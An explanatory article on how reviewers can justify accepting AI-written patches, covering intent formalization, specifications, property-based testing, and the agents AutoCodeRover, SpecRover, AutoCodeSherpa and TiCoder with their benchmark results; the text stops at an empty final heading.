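# Intent Extraction and Program Analysis as Justification for AI-Generated Code

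## What a reviewer of AI-written code has to decide

A coding agent is a language model that works on a code base by calling tools, such as a search function, an editor and a test runner, and chooses its own next step. A developer describes a bug or a missing feature in ordinary language. The agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and returns a patch, a proposed set of edits to the existing code. On GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code, the patch arrives as a pull request, which developers can review before the change becomes part of the project. In code review, they read and question the change until someone merges it, rejects it or sends it back. According to GitHub's documentation, a reviewer can send a change back to GitHub's own agent, Copilot, just by leaving a comment, and Copilot then adds its corrections to the same pull request.

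Tests usually run before the reviewer reads the code. Most projects keep a regression test suite, a collection of tests that the existing code already passes, and automated systems run such tests on each new change, as Kumari explains in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*. The suite fails if the patch breaks something that used to work and a test covers it. A reviewer therefore often sees a pull request whose tests have all passed and whose code looks tidy. GitHub's May 2026 guide, *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, opens with a developer who merges such a change without noticing that an agent wrote it, and it treats the ease of that approval as the problem.

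Agents started over 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. These figures count pull requests, not lines of code, and don't show how much of each draft people rewrote before merging it.

Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues argue in *Agentic AI Software Engineer* (2025) that developers have accepted other people's code partly because a human author can take the blame. A reviewer can also question the author and consider their reputation in the organisation. The paper admits that this assurance is imperfect, since developers sometimes leave. Agents offer less of it, so the paper calls for testing, program analysis and formal proof to make up the difference.

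A justification is anything that accompanies a patch as a reason to accept it, such as a test, a specification, a proof or an explanation. Developers ask for one. When the Copilot agent proposed a fix in the public repository of .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, the lead developer asked "what causes us to get into this situation in the first place?" (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, *AutoCodeSherpa*, 2025). *Trusted Automated Programming* (Păsăreanu, Roychoudhury and Singla, 2025) lists two broader questions among the aims of a meeting of 28 researchers at Shonan, Japan, in January 2025: what evidence is enough to let model-written code into a project, and should the bar be higher than for code that a person wrote?

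### One request, two programs

Suppose a developer asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of integers. She may want to keep one copy of each element, so that [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,2,3,4], or she may want to drop every element that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) takes this example from HumanEval, a set of small Python problems for testing language models. In the HumanEval problem, the programmer wanted the second behavior.

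Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the code that a model typically writes for this request:

```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

The function turns the elements into the keys of a dictionary, which stores each key once in order of first appearance, and then turns the keys back into a list. The code is short and idiomatic. It is correct if the developer wanted one copy of each element but wrong if she wanted [1,3,4], and a reviewer who reads only the code cannot tell which she wanted. Many tests would not help either, because both versions of the function return [1,2,3] for [1,2,3] and an empty list for an empty list. The code passes tests built from such inputs regardless of which version she wanted.

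Her intent is what she wants the program to do. Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap. It is as old as programming, but he thinks AI widens it, because models produce code faster than people can examine it and the code looks right even when it is wrong. He adds that a human developer resolves an ambiguity like this one through domain knowledge and conversation, while a model resolves it by statistical pattern-matching with no grounding in what the user wants. This seems fair for a model that sees only one sentence, but it is too strong for an agent that can search the repository, where an old test or code that calls the function may show which list the rest of the program expects.

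### Writing down what the code should do

A specification is a statement of what code should do, and it is formal if a machine can check code against it. For a single function it usually has two parts. The precondition is what must hold before the function runs, and the postcondition is what must hold when it returns. For the developer who wants repeated elements gone, Lahiri writes the postcondition as two assertions, Python statements that stop the program if a condition is false. Apart from the variable names, they read:

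```python
assert all(numbers.count(n) == 1 for n in output)
assert all(n in output for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1)
```

The first line requires every element of the output to occur exactly once in the input. The model's function violates this on [1,2,3,2,4], because its output contains a 2 and the input has two. The second line requires every element that occurs exactly once in the input to appear in the output. Without the second line, a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

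When Endres and colleagues gave the ambiguous description to GPT-4, it produced a postcondition for each reading. One was in effect Lahiri's first line. The other required the input and output to contain the same number of distinct values, which is true of [1,2,3,4] and false of [1,3,4]. Both are defensible translations of the English. Only the developer could pick the right one, but she could do so by reading a single unambiguous line.

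Computer scientists write the relation between code and specification as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. The triple is partially correct if, whenever C starts in a state that satisfies P and terminates, it ends in a state that satisfies Q. Total correctness also requires that C terminate. Let P be "numbers is a list of integers", C the model's function and Q the two assertions above. The triple fails on [1,2,3,2,4]. If P is instead "numbers is a list of integers without repeats", the triple holds for the same code, but only because the function no longer has any repeats to handle. A reviewer therefore has to read the precondition as closely as the postcondition.

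Specifications can go wrong in two directions. A specification is sound if it accepts every correct behaviour (Endres and colleagues use the word "correct" for this) and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. A postcondition that consists of the word "true" is perfectly sound and worthless. Lahiri describes a way to measure both properties on a test suite T of pairs (i, o), each an input with its right output:

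- The specification is sound with respect to T if it holds on every pair (i, o).
- Its completeness is the share of cases in which it fails after o gives way to an altered output o′.

His own two assertions show how hard the second property is to get. On the input [1,2,3,2,4], they correctly accept [1,3,4] and reject both [1,2,3,4] and the empty list. But they also accept [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4], because neither assertion constrains the output's order or forbids repeated elements in it. Whether that matters depends on what the developer wanted.

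### Checking the code

Every test needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is right. In an ordinary test the oracle is an expected value, such as [1,3,4] for the input [1,2,3,2,4], and whoever writes it has to know what the code is meant to do. For a bug report the most useful oracle is often a reproducer test, which fails on the reported bug and passes once a patch has fixed it.

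Păsăreanu and colleagues observe that software engineers are reluctant to write formal specifications, that large systems generally lack any formal description of intent, and that much automated testing therefore relies on very simple oracles. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, often counts any run that does not crash as a success. It has found a huge number of security holes this way, but it would not flag `remove_duplicates` on either reading.

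A property-based test uses a stated property as its oracle and checks it on many generated inputs. With Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, the running example looks like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given
from hypothesis.strategies import lists, integers

@given(lists(integers()))
def test_remove_duplicates(numbers):
    output = remove_duplicates(numbers)
    assert all(numbers.count(n) == 1 for n in output)
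    assert all(n in output for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1)
```

The library generates lists of integers, calls the function on each and evaluates the two assertions. The model's version fails once a generated list contains a repeated integer. If a function does not accept every input, the precondition filters the generated inputs. In an example from Kang and colleagues, the test for a reciprocal function discards x = 0 and then checks that x multiplied by the result differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁹. In terms of the Hoare triple, the test samples inputs that satisfy P, runs C and checks whether Q holds, so it can refute the triple but not prove it.

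Lahiri ranks three ways to check the same postcondition by the inputs they cover. Tests, including property-based ones, cover finitely many inputs, all before release. Assertions left in the running program cover every input that users supply, but they detect a fault only after it has occurred, and they can slow the program considerably. On a list of 100,000 different numbers, the first of the two assertions alone needs ten billion comparisons, because it scans the whole list once for every element, while the function itself makes a single pass. A proof covers every input that the precondition permits, but the verifier, the program that checks the proof, usually requires a language designed for the purpose, such as Dafny or Verus, and a richer specification than most projects have.

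Tests and run-time assertions are forms of dynamic analysis, which gathers information about a program by running it. Static analysis derives facts about a program's behaviour without running it, and could establish, for example, that `remove_duplicates` never modifies the list it receives. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Automatic analyses therefore approximate, and each raises some false alarms, misses some faults or sometimes gives no answer.

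### Earlier substitutes for intent

Researchers looked for ways around the missing specification long before language models could write code. Daikon, a tool that Michael Ernst and colleagues presented in 1999, observed a program as it ran and inferred its likely invariants, which are properties that held throughout the observed runs. As Lahiri points out, such a tool cannot capture what the user wanted beyond the behaviour it observes, so on the model's `remove_duplicates` it would at best describe the wrong function accurately. Automated program repair instead used the test suite as a substitute for the user's intent, and a tool tried edits until the failing tests passed. Researchers in that field call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct, and overfitting if it passes them but is wrong on cases they don't cover. In the running example, a crude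 overfitting patch would return [1,3,4] whenever the input is [1,2,3,2,4] and leave the function unchanged for every other list. Kang and colleagues see the same long-standing problem in the wrong patches that today's agents produce and that pass a limited set of tests.

The standard way of scoring coding agents works this way too. *SWE-bench* (2023) contains 2,294 problems drawn from real GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests) and the matching pull requests in 12 Python projects. According to *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), an agent solves a problem if its patch passes both the hidden tests that expose the issue and the hidden regression tests that passed before the patch. However, *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found that some passing patches were incorrect.

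### The reasons on offer

A reviewer could accept the `remove_duplicates` pull request for any of five reasons. The agent may have inferred a specification from her request and the surrounding code, and attached it to the patch so that she can see how it interpreted the request. It may have had her confirm the specification, perhaps by asking which list she expects back for [1,2,3,2,4]. A verifier may have checked a proof of the code, in which case she reads only the specification. Tools and models that had no part in writing the patch may have analysed it. Finally, she or a colleague may understand the change and be willing to answer for it. A project can combine these approaches, but they place the burden on different people or tools and fail in different ways.

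Three disputes apply to all of them. Researchers disagree about whether an agent can recover the intent without asking, which for this function depends on whether anything in the repository shows what the callers need. They also disagree about whether a change that passes its checks is right, since a person or a model had to write the checks too. And it is uncertain whether developers can judge the justifications they receive. For instance, a busy reviewer who sees Lahiri's two assertions might not notice that [1,1,3,4] passes both.

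## Inferring the intent and attaching it to the patch

A developer who doubts a colleague's patch can ask the colleague what the changed function should do. Roychoudhury and colleagues say this is one reason developers trust code written by people. To give developers a reason to trust an agent's patch, they want the agent to infer what the code should do, write it down and submit it with the patch. They argue that for fifty years software engineers have worried mainly about scale, meaning how to divide a huge program among many teams. As more of each program comes from models and other sources that developers have no particular reason to trust, the researchers expect "programming with trust" to matter at least as much.

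A detailed prompt can often describe what a whole system should do, but it rarely covers the individual functions that a patch changes. If the agent infers preconditions and postconditions for these functions, the developer can compare the code with a statement of its purpose and check whether the agent's tests expect the right outputs.

Roychoudhury and colleagues list inferred specifications as one of four sources of trust, alongside tests, proofs and guardrails. Tests give an initial degree of trust. The agent derives inputs and expected outputs from the request and checks its patch against them. Specifications add an explanation. Proofs give more trust than testing alone, if the model writes its code in a verifier's language and includes the assertions the verifier needs. Guardrails are filters around the model that block malicious prompts and scan code for vulnerabilities. They protect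 against sabotage and security holes, but a version of `remove_duplicates` could pass them all and still return the wrong list.

### Reading intent from the structure of the code

Roychoudhury's group at the National University of Singapore built and evaluated three agents that put this idea into practice. *AutoCodeRover* (Zhang, Ruan, Fan and Roychoudhury, 2024) starts from the premise that a program's structure already records roughly what its developers intended. The agent parses the project into an abstract syntax tree, which represents code as nested classes, methods and statements, and the model searches the tree with seven functions. For example, `search_class` returns only the signature of a class, including the methods it contains, and `search_method_in_class` returns the full code of one method.

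In each round of the search, the model picks the searches it needs, reads the results and decides whether it understands the issue well enough to name the places that need a change. In one case, a user of Django, a framework for building websites, asked for an error message from the class `ModelChoiceField` to show the invalid value that someone had entered. The agent wrongly guessed that the class had a method named `clean`, but the class signature listed two methods that the request had not mentioned, `validate` and `to_python`. The agent had also looked up a sibling class, `ModelMultipleChoiceField`, whose error message already included the invalid value. It changed `to_python` to do the same, and the patch passed the developers' tests. Nobody had written a specification for this, but the sibling class showed how Django's developers handle such messages. Roychoudhury (2026), in *Agentic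 AI for Software*, calls this implicit intent.

If the project has suitable tests, AutoCodeRover can also use spectrum-based fault localisation, a statistical method that guesses where a bug lies from which tests run which code. Code is suspicious if failing tests run it often and passing tests run it rarely. *Nopol* (2018), a paper on an earlier repair tool, gives a widely used formula, Ochiai, in this form:

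```
susp(s) = failed(s) / √( total_failed × ( failed(s) + passed(s) ) )
```

Here failed(s) and passed(s) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the piece of code s, and total_failed is the number of all failing tests. The score lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a project has ten tests, of which two fail:

| Method | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
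| A | 2 | 2 | 2 / √(2 × 4) = 0.71 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 2 / √(2 × 10) = 0.45 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Both failing tests run A and B, but every passing test runs B too, so B is probably shared code that works. A is the best place to start.

The method depends on the quality of the tests. *SBEST* (2024) reports that only 3.33% of the crash-report bugs in its study had a test that exposed the fault. A failing test can also hide a second fault. According to *Studying the Impact of Early Test Termination Due to Assertion Failure* (2025), code that would have run after the failed assertion scores 0 if no other test reaches it.

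On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem subset of SWE-bench, AutoCodeRover solved 57 problems without fault localisation and 66 with it. The gain is hard to interpret because Zhang and Fan supplied the tests that the developers had written for each fix, and such tests usually don't exist when a user reports a bug. The agent also used these tests to reject failing patches and try again, so some of the nine extra solutions may have come from the retries.

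A single case provides better evidence. A Django user illustrated a bug with two example classes, `Product` and `Order`, and the agent wasted its search on them. When given a list of the five most suspicious methods, it looked up the third and fifth, which fitted the wording of the report better than the first. One of the two was the method the developers had changed to fix the bug.

AutoCodeRover solved 78 of the 300 problems over three runs without fault localisation. The researchers compared these patches with the developers' own and judged 51 correct. In some of the other 27, the model followed a bug report in which the reporter had suggested a fix that the developers did not adopt, or had mentioned only one of several similar cases. Zhang and Fan conclude that an issue description, like a test suite, can be an incomplete specification.

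### From a bug report to a specification for each function

*SpecRover* (Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2024), the successor to AutoCodeRover, divides the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions, and has them record the intended behaviour along the way. AutoCodeRover did not record the intent it inferred.

The paper's main example is a SWE-bench problem from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library for Python. A user reported that the function `mutual_info_score`, which compares two sets of labels, crashed on an array of strings such as 'a' and 'b', although the same call had worked in version 0.21.1. The error was a failure to convert the string 'b' to a number.

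SpecRover's reproducer agent first writes a reproducer test from the report. A context retrieval agent then receives the report, the test and its output, and explores the code with AutoCodeRover's search functions. In this case it reached `check_array`, which validates arrays and converts their contents to numbers in two separate places.

Whenever the agent retrieves a piece of code, SpecRover prompts it to summarise how that code should behave for the issue to be resolved. For `check_array`, it wrote that the function should validate the array but skip the conversion if it finds non-numeric strings. This summary is the inferred specification. It is a few sentences of informal English, but it is much closer to the code than the user's report, which describes how the library as a whole misbehaves. The patching agent receives a list of pairs (L₁, Spec₁), (L₂, Spec₂) and so on, each containing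 a code location and its summary. The pairs divide a project-wide problem into several smaller tasks of writing a single function from a description, which language models were already good at.

The first patch for `check_array` was wrong because it caught the error at the first conversion but not at the second. A reviewer agent ran the reproducer test on the original and patched programs, and the patched program still failed with the same error. The reviewer explained that the patch "still tries to convert the array to float later in the code". The patching agent used this feedback to handle both conversions, and the second patch was correct.

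The reviewer agent's prompt attributes the test to one engineer and the patch to another, and warns that both may be wrong. The warning matters because a model wrote the test as well as the patch. In a problem from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the reproducer test compared an object with a piece of text that looked like it. The comparison could never succeed, so every patch would have failed the test. The reviewer agent identified the mistake, rejected the test and approved the patch, which was correct.

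An approved patch goes through the project's regression tests. If any fail, SpecRover starts again, up to three times. But a correct patch sometimes has to break an old test, for instance when it changes which arguments a function takes. If no candidate passes everything, a selection agent rereads the issue, compares the candidates and picks one. The developer can then receive the following with the patch:

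- the locations that SpecRover changed, each with its intended behaviour
- the reproducer test
- the reviewer agent's reason for approving the patch, if it did
- the selection agent's reason for its choice, if it had to make one

This evidence is most useful when the patch is hard to read. In pytest, a testing framework, SpecRover fixed a wrong line number with a patch that touched 51 lines, mostly because their indentation changed. The reviewer agent explained that the patch moved one calculation out of a conditional block, which a developer can understand before reading the code.

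### How often the inferred intent was right

In 2024, running mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SpecRover solved 93 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.65 per issue. Today's agents solve far more, but the breakdown of SpecRover's mistakes is still informative.

Ruan and colleagues checked the reviewer agent on the 119 problems for which SpecRover had produced a reproducer test. They counted a patch as accepted if the agent judged both the patch and the test correct.

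| | Patch was correct | Patch was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 26 | 26 |
| Not accepted | 16 | 51 |

The agent's verdict was right in 77 of 119 cases (64.7%). It accepted 61.9% of the correct patches (its recall), and 50.0% of the patches it accepted were correct (its precision), so a developer who merged every accepted patch would have been wrong half the time. Ruan and colleagues point out that this precision is more than 1.8 times that of the next-best agent, which showed users every patch it made. However, that agent's figure covers all 300 problems, while SpecRover's covers only the 119 with a reproducer test. Within those 119, 42 patches were correct before any review, so the reviewer agent raised the share of correct patches from 35% to 50%. This is a smaller improvement than the 1.8-fold comparison suggests, and it depends on how many patches were correct to begin with.

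Ruan and colleagues also compared the 93 patches that passed the benchmark's tests with the developers' fixes, and found 56 of them equivalent in behaviour. Of the other 37, 29 changed the right methods but changed them wrongly. They consider such patches useful because they point to the right place. These patches are less reassuring for a reviewer, who sees passing tests and a plausible explanation and cannot tell whether a patch is equivalent to the developers' fix.

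The SpecRover paper evaluated the specifications themselves by comparing the function summaries with the titles of the developers' pull requests. In 72 of 101 cases (71%), the two expressed a similar intent. The test was lenient because it excluded every issue in which SpecRover had patched a different method from the developers, and because a one-line title gives little detail. For example, "Remove duplicates from the list" would match a summary of either version of `remove_duplicates`.

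SpecRover failed on 207 problems. It changed the wrong place in 61 of them and made an incorrect change at the right place in 39. The other 107, more than half, had descriptions labelled ambiguous by the reviewers of SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the benchmark. SpecRover might have failed on some of these anyway, and the paper does not report how many ambiguous issues it solved. Still, the count suggests that a better search would not have been enough for many of them, because only the user had the missing information. An agent could ask for it, but SpecRover deliberately works without user feedback.

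Inference is easier when the intent is hardly in doubt, as with memory errors, since nobody wants a function to write past the end of its memory. Ruan and colleagues gave SpecRover a crash report from the Linux kernel that contained little more than the type of memory error and the chain of function calls that led to it. SpecRover inferred that the faulty function should check the sizes in an incoming message before copying its contents, and it produced a correct patch. A crash report would not settle a matter of preference, such as whether a function should keep one copy of a repeated number.

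### Explanations that can fail

A model's explanation of its own patch is weak evidence that the patch is correct. A model that misunderstands a bug can write a wrong patch and then explain it fluently, because the same misunderstanding produces both. SpecRover's test can be run and can fail, but its summaries and reasons are in English, so only a reader can check them.

Kang and colleagues respond to this weakness with AutoCodeSherpa, an agent that explains a bug in a form that a computer can run. Its explanations describe the bug rather than any particular patch, so they can test patches from other agents. Each explanation has three parts, which the researchers define with Hoare triples. If C is the buggy program, then:

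- The input condition I describes inputs that trigger the bug. Every input that satisfies I must do so.
- The output condition O describes the visible symptom. It holds at the end of a run only if the bug has occurred, and the triple {I} C {O} must be partially correct.
- An infection condition F describes the faulty state inside the program at a particular line. If C₁ is the part of the program that runs before that line, both {I} C₁ {F} and {not I} C₁ {not F} must be partially correct. In other words, F is true at that line for the inputs that trigger the bug and false for all others.

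The triple {I} C {O} therefore specifies what the program does wrong. A successful patch must make it false, and no input that satisfies I should still produce the symptom.

In another example from SymPy, a user had defined two functions, f and g, and expected f(g(2)) to evaluate to 16, but SymPy returned the expression unchanged. AutoCodeSherpa's input condition covered all integers x within a certain range, and its output condition was that f(g(x)) yields a formula instead of a number. The infection condition, at two lines of the method that evaluates functions, was that the argument of a function is itself a function. The developer can see from this that the bug occurs because one line of the method cannot handle such an argument, and the program falls through to its error-handling code.

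#### Generating and refining the conditions

AutoCodeSherpa has a model list several inputs that should reproduce the bug, with the expected and actual output of each. The model generalises these into a property-based test, with an input generator expressing I and an assertion expressing O. AutoCodeSherpa then runs the test on the buggy program. If some inputs fail for reasons unrelated to the report, the model narrows I or makes O more specific. If some inputs do not fail, it narrows I until every generated input fails. It does not loosen O instead, because a looser symptom might also match a correct program.

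To infer the infection conditions, a second agent uses AutoCodeRover's search to find suspicious functions. A third agent picks lines that every generated input reaches and proposes a condition for each line. A condition is too strong if it is false for an input that triggers the bug, and too weak if it is true during a test unrelated to the bug. The agent gets up to five attempts to repair a condition that fails either check. All these checks sample inputs, so they cannot prove that a condition is correct.

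Kang and colleagues evaluated AutoCodeSherpa with GPT-5 mini on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. It produced a property-based test for 433 of them. The input condition was correct in 85.7% of these tests and the output condition in 79.0%. Both were correct in 318 tests, which is 73% of the tests but only 64% of all 500 problems. It also generated 1,001 infection conditions across only 289 problems, and 79.7% of these conditions were correct.

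Running the explanations made them considerably better. About half of GPT-5 mini's first drafts (246 of 477) were correct. Refinement repaired 83 wrong drafts and broke two correct ones. It also discarded 44 drafts, 35 of them wrong. With DeepSeek-V3.2, refinement raised the share of correct tests from 39% to 72%, almost as high as with GPT-5 mini.

#### Rejecting wrong patches

AutoCodeSherpa then used the property-based tests to judge 396 patches written by SpecRover, 245 wrong and 151 correct. The evaluation compared its verdicts with SpecRover's own and with those from reproducer tests written by OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent.

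| | Wrong patches rejected (of 245) | Correct patches rejected (of 151) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeSherpa | 105 | 19 | 48.5% |
| OpenHands | 47 | 15 | 40.7% |
| SpecRover | 29 | 4 | 40.5% |

The comparison with OpenHands is fairer than the one with SpecRover, because AutoCodeSherpa and OpenHands both used GPT-5 mini, while SpecRover's verdicts came from its earlier published results. AutoCodeSherpa rejected more than twice as many wrong patches as OpenHands and only four more correct ones. But it still accepted 140 wrong patches, slightly more than half of all the patches it accepted.

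The 140 misses show what a runnable explanation leaves out. In 53 cases, the test checked only for an exception, so any patch that stopped the exception passed. In 51 cases, the issue described the faulty behaviour but not the correct behaviour, so the test could not check for the correct behaviour. In the other 36, the patch fixed the reported problem, but the developers had changed more than the report asked for. It seems unfair to blame AutoCodeSherpa for these 36.

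An explanation can also run as intended and still mislead. Django has two functions named `urlize`, one of which is a wrapper that calls the other. When a user reported a bug in `urlize` without specifying which, AutoCodeSherpa built its conditions around the wrapper. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations sometimes capture something that accompanies a bug rather than its cause.

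So the reply to the objection partly succeeds. An explanation that can fail is better evidence than one that can't, and the refinement results show that many drafts do fail. But the agent still derives the explanation from the user's report. If it reads "remove duplicates" as "keep one copy of each", it can write a property-based test that requires [1,2,3,4], and the model's function will pass that test on thousands of generated inputs. The test checks the code against the agent's reading of the request, which may be wrong.

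The explanations contain useful information about bugs. When Kang and colleagues gave them to Agentless, a simple repair tool with a fixed sequence of steps, the share of its patches that passed the developers' reproducer tests rose from 29.2% to 47.0%. They also examined 30 bugs that Agentless still could not fix. In 46.7% of them, the explanation described how the bug arose but did not specify what the program should do instead. The evaluation did not include developers, so it did not test whether such explanations help people judge patches.

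### From research agent to SonarQube

SonarSource, the company behind the static analysis tool SonarQube, acquired AutoCodeRover in February 2025. *AutoCodeRover Agentic Program Repair for SonarQube Issues* describes how AutoCodeRover's developers turned it into the SonarQube Remediation Agent, which suggests fixes for SonarQube's warnings during pull request review. Sarkar (2026), in *Beyond finding issues*, announced a closed beta on 11 February 2026 and an open beta in March. Sonar's *Get pull request fix suggestions* lists the agent as part of a separate paid subscription, with pull request fixes available only on GitHub.

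According to Sonar, the product rescans each fix in an isolated environment to confirm that the original warning is gone and that no new vulnerability has appeared. It then opens a pull request that summarizes the violations it resolved. Sonar also promises that nothing enters a customer's code without the customer's approval.

Intent is much easier to infer here than from a user's bug report. A warning about a password in the source code specifies what has to change, and the second scan checks exactly that. A reviewer learns less from the scan about everything else the code should do. Deleting a function would remove every warning in it, but the reviewer would need tests or her own judgement to see that the program had lost functionality.

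In his 2026 talk, Roychoudhury sketches a more general design in which one agent writes a patch and another checks it. The coding agent would submit its changes with tests, explanations and proofs, and the validation agent would infer the intent as prose, a formal contract or a symbolic constraint. It would then check the code against that intent by testing or proof and send any counterexample to a repair agent. A separate validation agent is less likely to repeat the coding agent's mistake, although both may well interpret an ambiguous sentence the same way.

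*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) sets a higher standard by calling an agent a software engineer only if it can work in a team under accountability, which includes feedback and negotiation with the people around it. A written specification attached to a patch does not meet that condition by itself, because a developer who disagrees with the specification also needs a way to correct it.

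## Asking the developer to confirm the intent

The user who wrote a request can correct an agent that has misread it, and Lahiri argues that nothing else can fully replace the user's answer. A test can show that code is wrong, but there is no similar independent check for a specification, because the intent it should match exists only in the user's head. For example, an agent could write a specification for `remove_duplicates` and prove that its code meets it without learning whether the user wanted to keep one copy of a repeated 2, giving [1,2,3,4], or remove every copy, giving [1,3,4].

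Lahiri and his colleagues at Microsoft Research want tools to translate a request into statements that a machine can check, and to consult the user about them. Lahiri calls this translation intent formalization. Users don't have time to confirm every statement, so he would focus their attention on the points where different models or agents would write code that behaves differently for the same prompt. On a list without repeats, for example, different readings of "remove duplicates" give the same result, so asking about such a list would waste the user's time.

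### From one test to a whole language

Lahiri arranges specifications on a scale according to how much of the intent they cover.

| Kind of specification | For `remove_duplicates` | How a machine uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,3,4] | Runs the code on that input |
| Code contract | The two Python assertions | Evaluates them whenever the code runs |
| Logical contract | A postcondition in Dafny | Tries to prove it for all permitted inputs |
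| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a notation for one kind of program | Generates the code from it |

A logical contract can use constructs that no program could execute, such as a statement about all integers. In Dafny, the two Python assertions become a single line:

```dafny
ensures forall n :: n in output <==> multiset(numbers)[n] == 1
```

The keyword `ensures` introduces a postcondition, and `<==>` means "if and only if". A number is in the output if it occurs exactly once in the input, and not otherwise. Domain-specific languages exist only for narrow fields, such as the notation for binary data formats from which the 3DGen project generates parsers.

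The more a specification covers, the harder it is to confirm. A developer can judge a test in seconds, but it only covers one input. The Dafny line specifies the output for every input, except for its order and any repeats, but the developer has to be able to read it. Lahiri regards the levels as complementary, since tests the developer has approved can help validate a postcondition.

### TiCoder: asking where the candidates disagree

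TiCoder, which Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) presented in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, works at the level of tests. It proceeds as follows:

1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of candidate tests from the request. Each test pairs an input with an expected output, which may be wrong.
2. TiCoder runs the tests on the programs and picks the test that divides them most evenly.
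3. It shows the developer this test and asks whether it matches her intent. She can answer yes, no or undefined. The last answer is for inputs that the function need not handle, such as −4 for a square root.
4. If she answers yes, TiCoder discards every program that fails the test. If she answers no, it discards every program that passes. If she answers undefined, it discards nothing.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests. She receives the tests she approved and the remaining programs, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass.

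*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik et al., 2024) gives the score used in step 2. G⁺ is the set of programs that pass test t, and G⁻ is the set that fail it. Programs that crash on the test are in neither set.

```
score(t) = min(|G⁺|, |G⁻|) / max(|G⁺|, |G⁻|)
```

The score is 1 if the programs split evenly and 0 if they all agree. An even split is best because TiCoder can then discard half the programs whichever way the developer answers.

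Suppose a model writes ten versions of `remove_duplicates`. Six keep one copy of each number and four drop every repeated number. Of those four, three preserve the order of the list and one sorts it. The model also writes three tests:

| Input | Expected output | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] | [1,2,3] | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| [1,2,3,2,4] | [1,2,3,4] | 6 | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| [3,1,2,2] | [3,1] | 3 | 7 | 3/7 = 0.43 |

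TiCoder shows the developer the second test first. She wants [1,3,4], so she rejects the test, and TiCoder discards the six programs that pass it. If she had approved it, TiCoder would have discarded the other four. The third test splits the remaining four programs three to one. She approves it because she wants to preserve the order, and TiCoder discards the version that sorts. She has settled two ambiguities without reading any code, and the approved test can go into the project's regression suite.

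In her first answer, she told TiCoder only that [1,2,3,4] was wrong. In a variant of the algorithm, she types in the correct output instead. TiCoder then discards more programs, because it can remove any that return something else, but typing the output takes her more effort and gives her more chances to make a mistake.

The method depends on disagreement among the candidates. If all ten programs had kept one copy of each number, every test would have scored 0, and TiCoder would have had no basis for asking about [1,2,3,2,4] before [1,2,3]. A misreading shared by all the candidates is therefore the hardest to find.

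A question to the developer can also fail to rule out any programs. For one benchmark problem, a model wrote 80 different programs, and TiCoder's highest-ranked test used an empty list. Eight programs passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, giving the test a score of 8/11, or 0.73. But the reference solution also crashed on an empty list, so the answer was "undefined" and TiCoder discarded no programs.

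### Results with a simulated user

Fakhoury and colleagues evaluated TiCoder on two sets of short Python problems, 427 from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Programs) and the 164 in HumanEval. Each model wrote 100 programs and 50 tests per problem. A simulated user answered TiCoder's questions by running the benchmark's hidden reference solution. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the top program was correct, for four of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

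| Model and benchmark | No questions | One question | Five questions | At least one of 100 programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k, MBPP | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo, HumanEval | 62.6 | 78.4 | 81.3 | 89.6 |
| code-davinci-002, HumanEval | 30.5 | 51.7 | 74.4 | 91.5 |
| CodeGen-6B, HumanEval | 11.4 | 15.3 | 29.6 | 43.6 |

TiCoder only discards and ranks programs, so its results cannot exceed those in the last column. With GPT-4-32k on MBPP, five questions closed about four-fifths of the gap to that limit, and the first question accounted for most of the gain. With CodeGen-6B, a much smaller model, they closed only a little over half of the gap. The limit was also far lower, because for 56% of the problems none of the model's 100 programs was correct.

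The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 45.97 percentage points within five questions, but the detailed results average about 33.5 points, even for the variant in which the user supplies correct outputs. The simulated user never makes a mistake, so Fakhoury and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what real users could achieve.

A developer could instead write a few tests and include them in the prompt. Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-32k on HumanEval. With all of the benchmark's tests in the prompt, 70.4% of the model's programs were correct, compared with 76.1% for TiCoder after one question. The model's code did not always pass the tests in the prompt, whereas TiCoder ran the programs and removed those that conflicted with the developer's answer. A modern agent can also run the tests and revise its code, so this advantage is probably smaller now, but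 somebody still has to decide which tests are right.

### Writing postconditions from prose

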